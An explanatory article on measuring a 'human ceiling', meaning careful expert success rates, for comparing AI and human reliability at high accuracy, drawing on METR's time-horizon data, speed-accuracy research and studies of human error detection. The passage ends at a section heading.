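# Human expert baselines for reliability: setting a performance ceiling for comparing AI and humans on high-accuracy tasks

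## What a human ceiling is and when a comparison needs one

A human ceiling is the success rate that qualified people reach on a set of tasks when their instructions, pay and tools are all designed to prioritize reliability. The term is used in benchmarking, which means giving an AI system a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results. To compare the system's score with human work, researchers hire people, called baseliners, to attempt the same tasks. Their measured performance is the human baseline. Most baselines record people working at an ordinary pace and level of care. Such a baseline is good enough for judging a system that fails half its tasks, but it can mislead when the system succeeds on 95% or 99% of them, because people in ordinary conditions often accept a lower success rate.

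Suppose a hundred engineers each try to fix the same bug in a program. Each submits one repair, which passes or fails on tests the engineer cannot see. They earn a flat fee and have other paid work waiting, and 80 pass. Another hundred, equally skilled, have as much time as they want, a large bonus for passing, and instructions to keep testing until they are sure, and 96 pass. In this invented example, the success rate, or share of attempts that meet the task's criterion, is 80% in the first group and 96% in the second. The 80% is default performance, which people reach under ordinary instructions, pay and time pressure. The 96% is the human ceiling. Solvability, which is whether at least one person, or some stated number of people, solved the task, is a much weaker measure than either. A single pass among the two hundred would have established it.

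When a developer reports solvability for a whole suite of tasks, readers can easily mistake it for a success rate. If ten people try every task independently, and each has a 30% chance on each task, at least one of them will succeed on about 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The developer could truthfully write that humans solved 97% of the suite, although each person would fail about 70% of the tasks.

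The two groups of engineers differed mostly in their stopping rule, the condition under which a person or an AI stops working and checking, and submits. An engineer with other jobs waiting may stop once the reported fault has gone away, while a careful one goes on to try odd inputs and reread the description. People make more errors when they work faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A ceiling may also include a check by a colleague, which is less useful when there is more dependence, the degree to which the second person's errors coincide with the first's. If both misread the bug report in the same way, the colleague will miss the resulting error.

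Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish performance from competence. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Chaz Firestone's argument that how researchers administer a task, to humans or to machines, can hide what either can do. The human ceiling is a more modest idea than competence because it is still a level of performance under particular conditions. Those conditions must be stated, and more time or better tools might raise the ceiling.

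Here, "high reliability" means a success rate of 95% or more, which is narrower than what engineers mean by the word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (limits on the harm a failure does). The paper scores consistent outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails a task every time scores 1, the maximum, as does an agent that always passes. A comparison of success rates does not measure these properties, so two systems that both pass 97% of tasks may still differ a great deal in how they fail on the other 3%.

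### The 95% and 99% charts, and the proposal they prompted

The proposal to measure a human ceiling came out of a 2025 exchange about the work of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. Staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, called baseliners, as they do it. They then fit a logistic curve (S-shaped, and here falling as tasks get longer) that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The X% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is X%, and METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%. An AI with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.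 On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% success rate is low for most work, so readers soon tried to extend the curves to higher rates. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a rough calculation in 2025. The best system in METR's paper had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%, so the horizon shrank by a factor of four as the odds of success rose from 1:1 to 4:1. If the horizon keeps shrinking in proportion to the odds, it would be about three minutes at 95% success (odds of 19:1) and less than a minute at 99% (99:1).

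On the forum LessWrong, the user LDJ charted this kind of extrapolation. For each of six models, LDJ took a smoothed curve of success against task length, found the task lengths at which it crossed 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and calculated the factor by which each was shorter than the model's 50% horizon. LDJ then averaged these factors across the six models and moved METR's trend line down by each average. Readers could use the resulting lines, which ran parallel to the original, to estimate when AI systems would complete tasks of a given length 95% or 99% of the time. LDJ had no human results at those levels to compare them with.

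A commenter doubted that the upper lines meant much, because METR's tasks probably contained enough ambiguity and label noise to make measurements at 95% or above meaningless, though 80% was probably sound. Label noise means errors in the answer key, tests or wording that cause correct work to be recorded as a failure, or the reverse. To study the upper range, the commenter proposed asking domain experts to focus on reliability and keep testing until they were very confident of success. Researchers would use the experts' success rate as the ceiling and compare it with the result of an AI given similar instructions. Ideally, they would also keep revising the tasks and the baselining until the experts passed more than 95% or so.

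The commenter's main reason was that neither people nor AI systems usually aim for such high reliability. The commenter therefore predicted that anyone who looks at the 95% level will underestimate AI progress. Faulty tasks and a habit of submitting after a quick check both lower the AI's score, although neither shows a lack of ability. A reader who then takes 95% as the human level also assumes people achieve a success rate that nobody has seen them reach on those tasks.

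LDJ accepted most of this, and said the charts were not meant to suggest that AI falls short of human level until it reaches 99%, since humans' own success rate on tasks of a given length might be below 99%, 90% or even 80%. LDJ lacked the resources to test people in the proposed way and suggested that METR might do it. LDJ agreed less about label noise, arguing that the smoothed curves and the averaging had largely dealt with it, though the margin of error might be wider at the top.

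That defence is weak because a test that rejects correct work rejects it from all six models. Averaging across them therefore cannot cancel the error, and a smoothed curve reproduces the errors in the points it is fitted to. A March analysis by METR (2026) of its own modelling choices gives more reasons for caution about the position of the upper lines. METR found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks and tends to slope too gently. For recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of curve presumably matters even more at 95% or 99%.

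The use of one fixed factor is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, requiring a slightly higher success rate should shorten the time horizon a lot where difficulty is nearly flat, but only a little where it rises steeply. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. This supports the slope of LDJ's lines but is little evidence for their height, and the dates depend on both.

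Revising the task set until experts exceed 95%, as the commenter proposes, could make the ceiling partly a result of the researchers' choices. Rewriting an ambiguous bug report fixes a flaw in the task, but dropping a bug because good engineers keep getting it wrong selects for tasks that experts can do. The resulting ceiling would still be a fair standard for an AI on the remaining tasks, but it would no longer show how reliable experts are at the work the tasks came from.

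### Ordinary work, careful work and fixed requirements

People who argue over 95% and 99% accuracy are often asking different questions about the same score. One may want to know whether the AI matches ordinary human work, another whether it matches careful human work, and a third whether it meets a requirement that doesn't depend on human performance. Only the comparison with careful work needs a human ceiling.

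For ordinary work, AI should be compared with people's default performance, which leaves the choice of which people to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. METR uses skilled professionals. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* analyzes METR's results by finding the task length at which the fitted curves for an AI and the baseliners cross. Up to that length, the AI is more reliable. For GPT-5 the crossing came at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. The same analysis objects to fixed thresholds in general because human reliability also falls as tasks get longer and harder, so an AI could outperform people at every length and still miss a 50% mark on the longest tasks. This objection is sound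 as far as it goes, but METR had asked its baseliners to work as quickly as possible, so the 4.5-hour figure compares GPT-5 only with people who were hurrying.

Suppose a payments company is deciding whether to let an AI repair the software that moves its customers' money. A senior engineer currently makes these repairs, tests each change for days, and has a colleague review it before release. The company wants to know whether the AI's repairs would fail more often than hers. A baseline from hurried contractors would make the AI look too reliable, while requiring 100% success would hold it to a standard the engineer doesn't meet either. The company needs the success rate of people who work as she does, which is a human ceiling. Any claim that AI has or has not reached human level in high-reliability work also needs a human ceiling.

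Some requirements don't depend on how well humans perform. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such requirements can also come from the consequences of failure. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) remarks that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are serious and people cannot easily verify the output.

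A threshold of this kind needs a derivation, and the 95% figure used in public debate often lacks one. Epoch AI wrote that real tasks often require 95% or more, with driverless cars as the classic example, but conceded that the right figure is unclear in general and that human success rates have some bearing on it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to excitement over METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, by arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that plenty of headroom remains at 80%, and more at 95%. This is a reasonable point about usefulness, since many jobs cannot tolerate failure half the time, but it doesn't establish how much of the headroom at 95% careful people would fill.

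The answers can easily differ. In the invented bug-fix example, an AI that passes 90% of the time beats ordinary engineers (80%) but falls short of careful ones (96%). It is reliable enough for an employer who needs 85%, but neither the AI nor a careful engineer working alone is reliable enough for an employer who needs 99%.

### Why the distinction matters in 2026

The choice between default performance and the ceiling changes the verdict only when the AI's success rate lies between them. A system that passes the bug fix half the time is worse than people on either measure, as most systems were for years on most demanding tests. Leading systems now score near the top of many test suites. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest systems fail too few of the tasks for the set to measure them well. By May,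 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that accuracy no longer separates the leading agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. The paper sorts 56 remaining failures by root cause and recommends also measuring reliability and efficiency. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), whose title refers to the limits of tests, not of human performance, makes the broader point that once systems pass the easy majority of items, only the remaining hard items distinguish them. A comparison with people then depends on the same few items. If an AI fails 3 tasks in 100, whether it is more reliable than careful experts depends on whether they would fail 1 or 6, and a baseline of people working quickly cannot show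 which.

METR has responded mainly by making its tasks harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found none useful. The harder tasks restore room for measurement at the 50% level. But a 95% horizon depends on much shorter tasks, and adding long ones doesn't show how often careful experts would pass the short ones.

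## Why people do not aim for very high reliability by default

A skilled person who hands in work with a 10% chance of error has often made a sensible decision. More checking would lower the chance, but beyond some point the time is better spent on other things. Higher pay for success makes more checking worthwhile, but it does much less to prevent lapses of attention, misunderstandings, and errors that people never look for because they feel sure the work is right.

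### Speed, accuracy and instructions

Psychologists have studied the speed-accuracy trade-off for more than a century. In a 1911 experiment, Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the research since then. The dominant explanation is sequential sampling, in which a person gathers noisy evidence piece by piece and answers when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. A higher threshold gives the noise more time to average out, so answers are slower but more often right.

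Each person sets their own threshold, and ordinary instructions do little to control it. Most behavioural studies ask for both speed and accuracy. The psychologist Edwards mocked this request, saying that any computing machine would reject it as insoluble. *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* notes that it is largely unpredictable whether participants will focus on accuracy or speed. Howell and Kreidler ran what Heitz considers the first true experiment on the trade-off, telling some groups to favour speed, some accuracy and some both.

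*A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports an experiment in which 39 people judged which of two quantities was larger under each of three instructions. When told to be accurate, they erred on 34.0% of trials and took 388 milliseconds on average. When told to be fast, they erred on 37.4% and took 248 milliseconds. Being careful therefore took about 57% more time and avoided three or four errors per hundred judgements. When told to be both fast and accurate, they erred on 36.0% and took 293 milliseconds, and neither figure differed significantly from the speed condition. People told to be both fast and accurate may work much as if told only to be fast, though a sample of 39 could easily miss a small difference.

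*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* reports a larger effect. Participants made errors on 9–10% of trials in blocks that emphasized accuracy, with median response times of 610–670 milliseconds, and on 16–24% in blocks that emphasized speed, with medians of 470–500 milliseconds. The instruction alone may not account for the whole difference, because the feedback also changed. Participants saw a message after each error in the accuracy blocks and after each response slower than 0.8 seconds in the speed blocks. In *Instructed speed and accuracy affect binding*, instructions changed error rates but had no general effect on response times, which a simple speed-accuracy trade-off would not predict.

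*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* concludes that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, because both also reflect the trade-off a person has chosen between the two. Heitz adds that people interpret an instruction such as "be accurate" differently, and that its effect on how they work may fade as the trials go on. Most of these experiments involved decisions of under a second and error rates well above 5%. They show that people can shift the trade-off when asked, but an engineer with a whole day for one repair has far more room to shift it.

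### When it pays to stop checking

Rewards also move the threshold. In Fitts's scheme, a fast, correct answer earned one point and a slow, wrong one lost a point. To favour accuracy, Fitts deducted half a point for a fast error and a tenth of a point for a slow correct answer. To favour speed, he swapped the two deductions. Heitz reports that such schemes changed both speed and accuracy even without verbal instructions. Swensson later used a simpler rule, which gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and deducted an amount proportional to the time taken for every answer, right or wrong.

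Someone deciding how long to check a finished piece of work faces a similar trade-off. The following model illustrates that decision with invented numbers and is not a result from the literature.

Let p₀ be the chance that the work contains a fatal error when the worker finishes the first version. Checking for t hours reduces this chance to

p(t) = p₀e^(−kt)

where k measures how quickly checks find errors. The worker gains B dollars if the work succeeds and values an hour at w dollars. After t hours of checking, the expected gain is B(1 − p₀e^(−kt)) − wt. At any moment, further checking lowers the chance of error at a rate of kp per hour, which is worth kBp dollars per hour. The worker should continue as long as this exceeds w, and stop when the chance of error has fallen to

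p* = w/(kB)

which takes (1/k) ln(p₀/p*) hours.

Suppose an engineer values her time at $100 an hour, her first version has a 30% chance of error, and k is 2 per hour, so every 21 minutes or so of checking halves the chance of error. If success is worth $500 to her, she stops after 33 minutes with a 10% chance of error. Getting down to 1% would take another 69 minutes, which are worth $115 to her, and would add only $45 to her expected reward. If success is worth $5,000, the same improvement adds $450, so she keeps checking and stops after 102 minutes in total with a 1% chance of error. If success is worth less than about $167, she submits the first version unchecked.

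With the same skill, the engineer succeeds 70%, 90% or 99% of the time depending on what success is worth to her. Stopping at 90% is therefore rational, and is little evidence of what she could do. B includes money, reputation and professional pride, but under a flat fee it is almost entirely reputation and pride. Asking people to work as quickly as possible, as METR asked its baseliners to do, has the same effect as a higher w.

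To reduce errors, the reward also has to grow much faster than the checking time. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% requires ten times the reward but only about three times as much checking. Hurried workers with a high error rate may need little extra time to reduce it, even if no ordinary bonus would persuade them to spend that time.

Simple laboratory tasks provide some support for the model. Heitz cites studies in which people came close to the threshold that earned the most reward per unit time, and adjusted when the best threshold changed. People also became slower and more accurate, without being told to, when there was a longer pause between one answer and the next problem, which reduces the benefit of hurrying, although not every participant reacted. The figure of k = 2 per hour, however, is not an estimate for real engineering work.

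### Errors that more checking does not find

People who inspect finished work miss many of its errors, although the formula assumes that enough checking will find any error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects detection rates from several fields. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. A single inspector reading a software module finds only 20–40% of its errors. In nine experiments on spreadsheet inspection, with more than 1,000 participants in total, the average detection rate was 60%.

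Average detection rates hide large differences between errors. In a study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest, half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and nobody found all 14. Haste doesn't fully explain why people miss errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, following a procedure meant to prevent hurrying. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors.

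If each inspection independently caught a random 60% of the errors, three inspections would leave only about 6%. Repeated checking helps much less if people overlook the same errors every time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether people repeat their misses by having them search for a letter T among many Ls. They showed each participant every display twice, without saying so, and counted the targets that the participant missed both times. If misses are random, the rate of double misses should equal the product of the miss rates for the first and second showings. If certain displays always cause a miss, it should equal the lower of those two rates.

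With white letters on a plain grey background, the misses were almost entirely random. Li and colleagues then put letters of varying contrast on a noisy background that roughly imitated a mammogram's texture. Misses of clear targets were still mostly random, but people tended to miss the faint ones twice. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, used clear but harder displays. People missed 22% of isolated targets and 31% of those crowded among other letters. The double-miss rates were, on average, 20% and 30% of the way from the rate expected if every miss were random to the rate expected if every miss were repeatable. At those averages, a second look would leave about 8% and 16% of the targets unfound, compared with 5% and 10% if every miss were random. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors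 in visual search are due to the target*, attribute the repeatable misses to the target itself.

In office work, a misunderstanding may be as hard to notice as a faint target. Panko's review describes a task in which people built a spreadsheet to price a wall. The task specified crews of two working three eight-hour days. More than half of the errors were omissions, and almost all of these came from leaving out the number of workers, days or hours. Omissions are especially hard to detect when they result from misinterpreting the situation. An engineer who misreads a bug report has the same problem, because she will check her fix against her misreading.

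The stopping model can allow for such errors. Let a be the chance of an error that the worker will never find. The total chance of error then falls towards a instead of zero, and she stops at p* = a + w/(kB). The results below use the earlier values and a = 5%.

| Value of success to the worker | Chance of error and checking time if all errors are findable | The same if 5 of the initial 30 points are unfindable |
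|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10% after 33 minutes | 15% after 27 minutes |
| $1,000 | 5% after 54 minutes | 10% after 48 minutes |
| $5,000 | 1% after 102 minutes | 6% after 97 minutes |
| $50,000 | 0.1% after 171 minutes | 5.1% after 166 minutes |

Raising the reward from $5,000 to $50,000 now lowers her error rate by less than one percentage point, and no reward gets her to a 95% success rate. Clearer task wording, better tests or a second person might get her there, because they can expose an error that she would miss however long she checked.

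### Lapses and rare targets

People sometimes miss errors that are easy to see. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) puts the miss rate for clearly visible Ts among Ls at 5–10%, which is high for work that must succeed 99% of the time.

People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Cancers are rarer still in routine mammography, at about 0.3% of cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also susceptible to this effect.

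One explanation is that after many searches that turn up nothing, people inspect less of each display before deciding that the target is absent. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold. This is consistent with the stopping model, since checking is worth less to a worker who believes that an error is unlikely.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed that rarity itself makes people overlook things in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They found that observers had often seen the rare target but pressed the usual "absent" key too quickly, and could catch the mistake when allowed to correct their last response. This explanation seems to hold mainly for easy searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect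 of rarity on detection. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not increase detection of rare targets, and neither did having two people search together.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. Sixty people each completed 1,420 searches, with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. Accuracy was lower when people's minds had wandered, and the drop was larger for those searching for rare targets. Target rarity often added little predictive power to statistical models that already included mind wandering.

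Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because the best models were usually only slightly better than the alternatives. The experiment assigned people to common or rare targets but could not assign them to mind wandering, so the causal claim is weaker than the title suggests. On displays without a target, people whose minds had wandered were slower as well as less accurate, so their errors did not come from trading accuracy for speed, and giving them more time would not have helped.

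Rewards help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. High stakes can also increase errors by causing stress. In a 1983 table by Swain and Guttman, reproduced in Panko's review, moderately high stress multiplies a skilled worker's normal error rate by five and a novice's by ten on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. Very low stress doubles it for both. A bonus for a benchmark task would probably not cause that much stress, but the table gives reason to doubt that raising the stakes always improves performance.

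These findings suggest that errors are harder to catch when the work is already good. If 99 repairs in 100 are sound, the checker is searching for a rare target. As the work improves, checks find errors less often, and the checker becomes more likely to lose focus or stop early. None of these experiments involved checking software, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### When people are confident and wrong

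The stopping model also assumes that the worker knows her own chance of error. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, tested this with students who built a two-year income statement from a written description. Those who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked who had got the task right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

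Experienced people can be overconfident too. Panko cites a study by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. Every developer made at least one error, and 63% of the spreadsheets contained errors, but on average the developers described themselves as "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

Checking does not necessarily correct overconfidence, because people gain confidence from finding errors and don't know about the ones they miss. In Panko's second experiment, 55 students built two spreadsheets each. Their average estimate of their chance of error fell from 49% before they began to 38% after they finished. Some of that drop may have been justified, since fixing errors improves the work. Panko also describes a ship-handling simulation in which watch officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels, avoided a collision,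 and gained confidence in their skill.

Overconfidence is a problem for any instruction to work until confident, including the one in the LessWrong proposal. Suppose the engineer in the stopping model stops when she believes her chance of error is 1%, but, like Panko's students, she estimates it at about a fifth of its true value. When she stops and sincerely reports that she is 99% sure, her real chance of error is about 5%. She has checked for 54 minutes, but she needed 102 to reach 1%.

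The factor of five comes from students with an 86% error rate and may not apply to experts whose error rate is near 1%. But there is little reason to expect overconfidence to disappear on demanding work. Panko describes the hard-easy effect as the most consistent finding in laboratory studies of overconfidence. As tasks become harder, accuracy falls but confidence falls only slightly. The instruction is therefore likely to fail most on difficult tasks, where additional checking is most useful.

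One advantage of the proposal over the spreadsheet experiments is that it tells experts to test their work. When a program crashes on an odd input, its author has evidence of a mistake no matter how confident she feels. But if she has misunderstood the task, the tests she writes herself will reflect the same misunderstanding.

Panko's second experiment also tested whether a warning would reduce errors. Before starting, 28 of the students read that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. They were initially less confident than the other 27, and 25% of them got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7%. Those percentages represent only about seven students and two students, so they are weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Even if the benefit is real, three-quarters of the warned students still made an error in at least one spreadsheet.

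### Occupations in which high reliability is normal

People in some occupations are expected to fail very rarely, even though they have the same limits of attention and judgement as everyone else. Their reliability comes largely from procedures that do not depend on their own sense of when a task is finished.

Such procedures are necessary because small error rates accumulate. Panko's review puts the normal error rate for simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of code or a formula, at 1–5%. At 1% per step, a task with 100 independent steps has a 63% chance of containing an error. To complete such a task correctly 95% of the time, a person could make an error on only about one step in 2,000, and for 99%, about one in 10,000. Experience does not reduce error rates by that much. In Swain and Guttman's table, novices have at most twice the error rate of skilled workers, and Panko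 reports that the rate falls little after about six months of practice.

Professional programmers and people who build spreadsheets make first-draft errors at similar rates. Large collections of industrial code inspections found errors in 1.9–3.7% of lines, while laboratory studies of spreadsheets found them in an average of 3.9% of cells. The main difference is that software projects usually devote about a third of their effort to finding and correcting errors after development. They assign inspections to teams of three to five or more people because a lone inspector misses so many errors. Organizations rarely require any such testing of spreadsheets. When auditors and other inspectors examined 85 working spreadsheets, they found errors in 94%.

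Software inspection also provides feedback, because teams report what they found after each inspection. Panko cites Shanteau's conclusion that experts tend to judge their own accuracy well only if they receive consistent, detailed information about their errors. Expert bridge players, who analyse the outcome of every hand, judge their accuracy well. Blackjack dealers see just as many outcomes but have no need to study them, and they judge their accuracy at blackjack no better than lay people do.

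Procedures can also expose people more often to the rare errors they are looking for. Only one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried improved the detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback on whether they were right. Airports similarly insert artificial images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. However, the remedy also led people to report more targets that were not there. In software, the equivalent would be a reviewer who finds more bugs but also sends back more sound code.

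Aviation training teaches people when to distrust their own perception. Panko gives the example of pilots flying through cloud, who learn to rely on their instruments instead of what they seem to see. An engineer who releases a repair only after it passes a fixed set of tests follows a similar rule.

Penalties give people a reason to follow such procedures but are a poor substitute for them. Patients can sue a radiologist who misses a cancer that is visible in hindsight, yet radiologists still miss as many as 30% of cancers, according to studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Some of the missed cancers are faint or ambiguous, but in more than a third of the misses the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer.

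A professional may be less reliable as a baseliner than she is at work. A software engineer who attempts a benchmark task alone lacks her usual tests, reviewers and reports of past errors, which do much to keep her failure rate down. A large bonus will make her check for longer, but she will still have less help than usual.

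## What METR's human baselines show about the choice of baseline

METR's time horizons are based on more than 800 human attempts at its tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR collected them to learn how long each task takes a skilled person, so it encouraged speed and used only the times from successful attempts. Others have since used the same attempts, including the failures, to judge how reliable people are. The attempts are weak evidence of reliability because many of the failures may reflect METR's pay scheme more than the participants' ability.

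### How METR hired and paid its baseliners

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined three sets of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. METR also wrote 66 tasks, called SWAA, which take people one to 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

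The contractors who attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR asked them to work as quickly as possible and paid one bonus for completing a task and another for completing it faster than other contractors.

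In the stopping model of the previous section, the success bonus makes checking more worthwhile, but the speed bonus makes each hour of it more expensive. When people submit matters a great deal on HCAST, since submitting too early is one of the few single mistakes that carry a penalty in METR's tasks.

RE-Bench instead gave baseliners a fixed eight hours to get the highest score they could, with AI tools allowed. METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. A pass mark of this kind fails a large share of the group however good its members are, so it cannot show whether skilled people do such work reliably.

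### How often they succeeded

The main text of the paper reports 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%. An appendix reports the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone, or 62%. The contractors failed more than a third of the time by either count.

METR had also confirmed that 100% of the tasks were solvable by having at least one person complete each one. Many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so Kwa and colleagues left their attempts out of the baseline. The hired professionals' success rate was therefore 51% or 62%, even though every task was solvable.

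On the SWAA tasks, METR's own employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. This is the only human result in the paper in the high-reliability range, and METR's procedure helped to raise it. METR dropped any of the original 71 tasks that more than one baseliner failed, and on fill-in-the-blank questions, employees could keep trying until they got the answer or chose to skip. Even so, GPT-3.5 also scored 95%, and the GPT-4 models scored 97–100%. METR was timing its staff to the second, and a careful person with a minute for each question would probably fail less than one time in twenty, so the equal scores don't establish that GPT-3.5 was as reliable as METR's staff at the small decisions of software work.

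### Why the contractors failed

Kwa and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of the human failures to causes that do not apply to AI systems. Some contractors lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues also blame METR's pay scheme, which gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

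In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, calls this a "perverse incentive" created by the success bonus. He adds that METR matched people to tasks by hand, so a baseliner with the right general background might never have used a tool the task required.

Suppose, for example, that the success bonus is $200 and hourly pay is the same for every task. A contractor who has been stuck for two hours believes that three more hours would give her a 60% chance of success. Those hours are worth $40 each in expected bonus. A new one-hour task with the same 60% chance is worth $120 an hour. She would earn more by quitting, and METR would then record a failure on a task she would probably have completed. An employee at work usually can't abandon a repair because an easier one is available.

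It is unknown how many failures better conditions would have prevented. To reach 95% on the same tasks, the contractors would have needed about 530 successes in 558 attempts, so the pay, the matching or boredom would have to have caused 244 of the 272 failures. On the appendix's count, they would have to have caused about 151 of 174. Both are close to nine in ten. METR's word "substantial" could mean nine in ten, but it could also mean three in ten, which would leave the contractors far below high reliability even under better conditions.

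METR ran into the same problem when it calculated the baseliners' time horizon with the method it uses for AI systems. It had paid them for up to eight hours per task, so it expected a 50% horizon of around eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues call this figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to come from the incentives. They note that, taken at face value, it implied that the best AI systems would overtake people within seven months.

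### The human curve

The LessWrong analysis *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes the curve that METR fitted to the baseliners and uses it as the human standard:

success = σ(2.55 − 0.39 log₂ d)

Here d is the task's length in minutes, measured by the time successful people took, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. At one minute the logarithm is zero, so the predicted success rate is σ(2.55), or 93%. Each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by about a third. For GPT-5, the numbers are 4.1 and −0.58, so its predicted success rate on a one-minute task is higher, at 98%, but its odds of success fall more steeply with each doubling.

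Solving for d gives the task length at which the curve reaches any success rate p:

d = 2^((2.55 − ln(p/(1 − p)))/0.39)

| Success rate | Human baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 minutes | 134 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 95% | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 1.6 seconds | 33 seconds |

These values are calculated from fitted curves, not measured. The calculation uses rounded parameters, but the unrounded ones give 98 minutes for people and 137 minutes for GPT-5 at the 50% level.

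Taken literally, the lower rows mean that experienced engineers are 95% reliable only on tasks shorter than half a minute, and 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than two seconds. GPT-5 would have been far more reliable than people at every level in the table. Anyone who used this curve as the human standard for the 95% and 99% charts would conclude that AI had passed it by August 2025.

The curve can't support that conclusion. Its values at high success rates depend on a few failures on short tasks, and those failures need not reflect difficulty. Suppose people abandon 5% of tasks at every length because of boredom or interruptions. Their success rate then cannot exceed 95% on even the easiest task. A logistic curve has to approach 100% as tasks get shorter, so it will place the 95% point at a tiny length that has little to do with skill. The curve also fits the SWAA results poorly. It predicts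 95% success on a 30-second task and 98% on a five-second one, but METR's employees succeeded on only 95% of tasks ranging from one to 30 seconds, even after METR had removed the tasks they had the most trouble with.

### Where the human and AI curves cross

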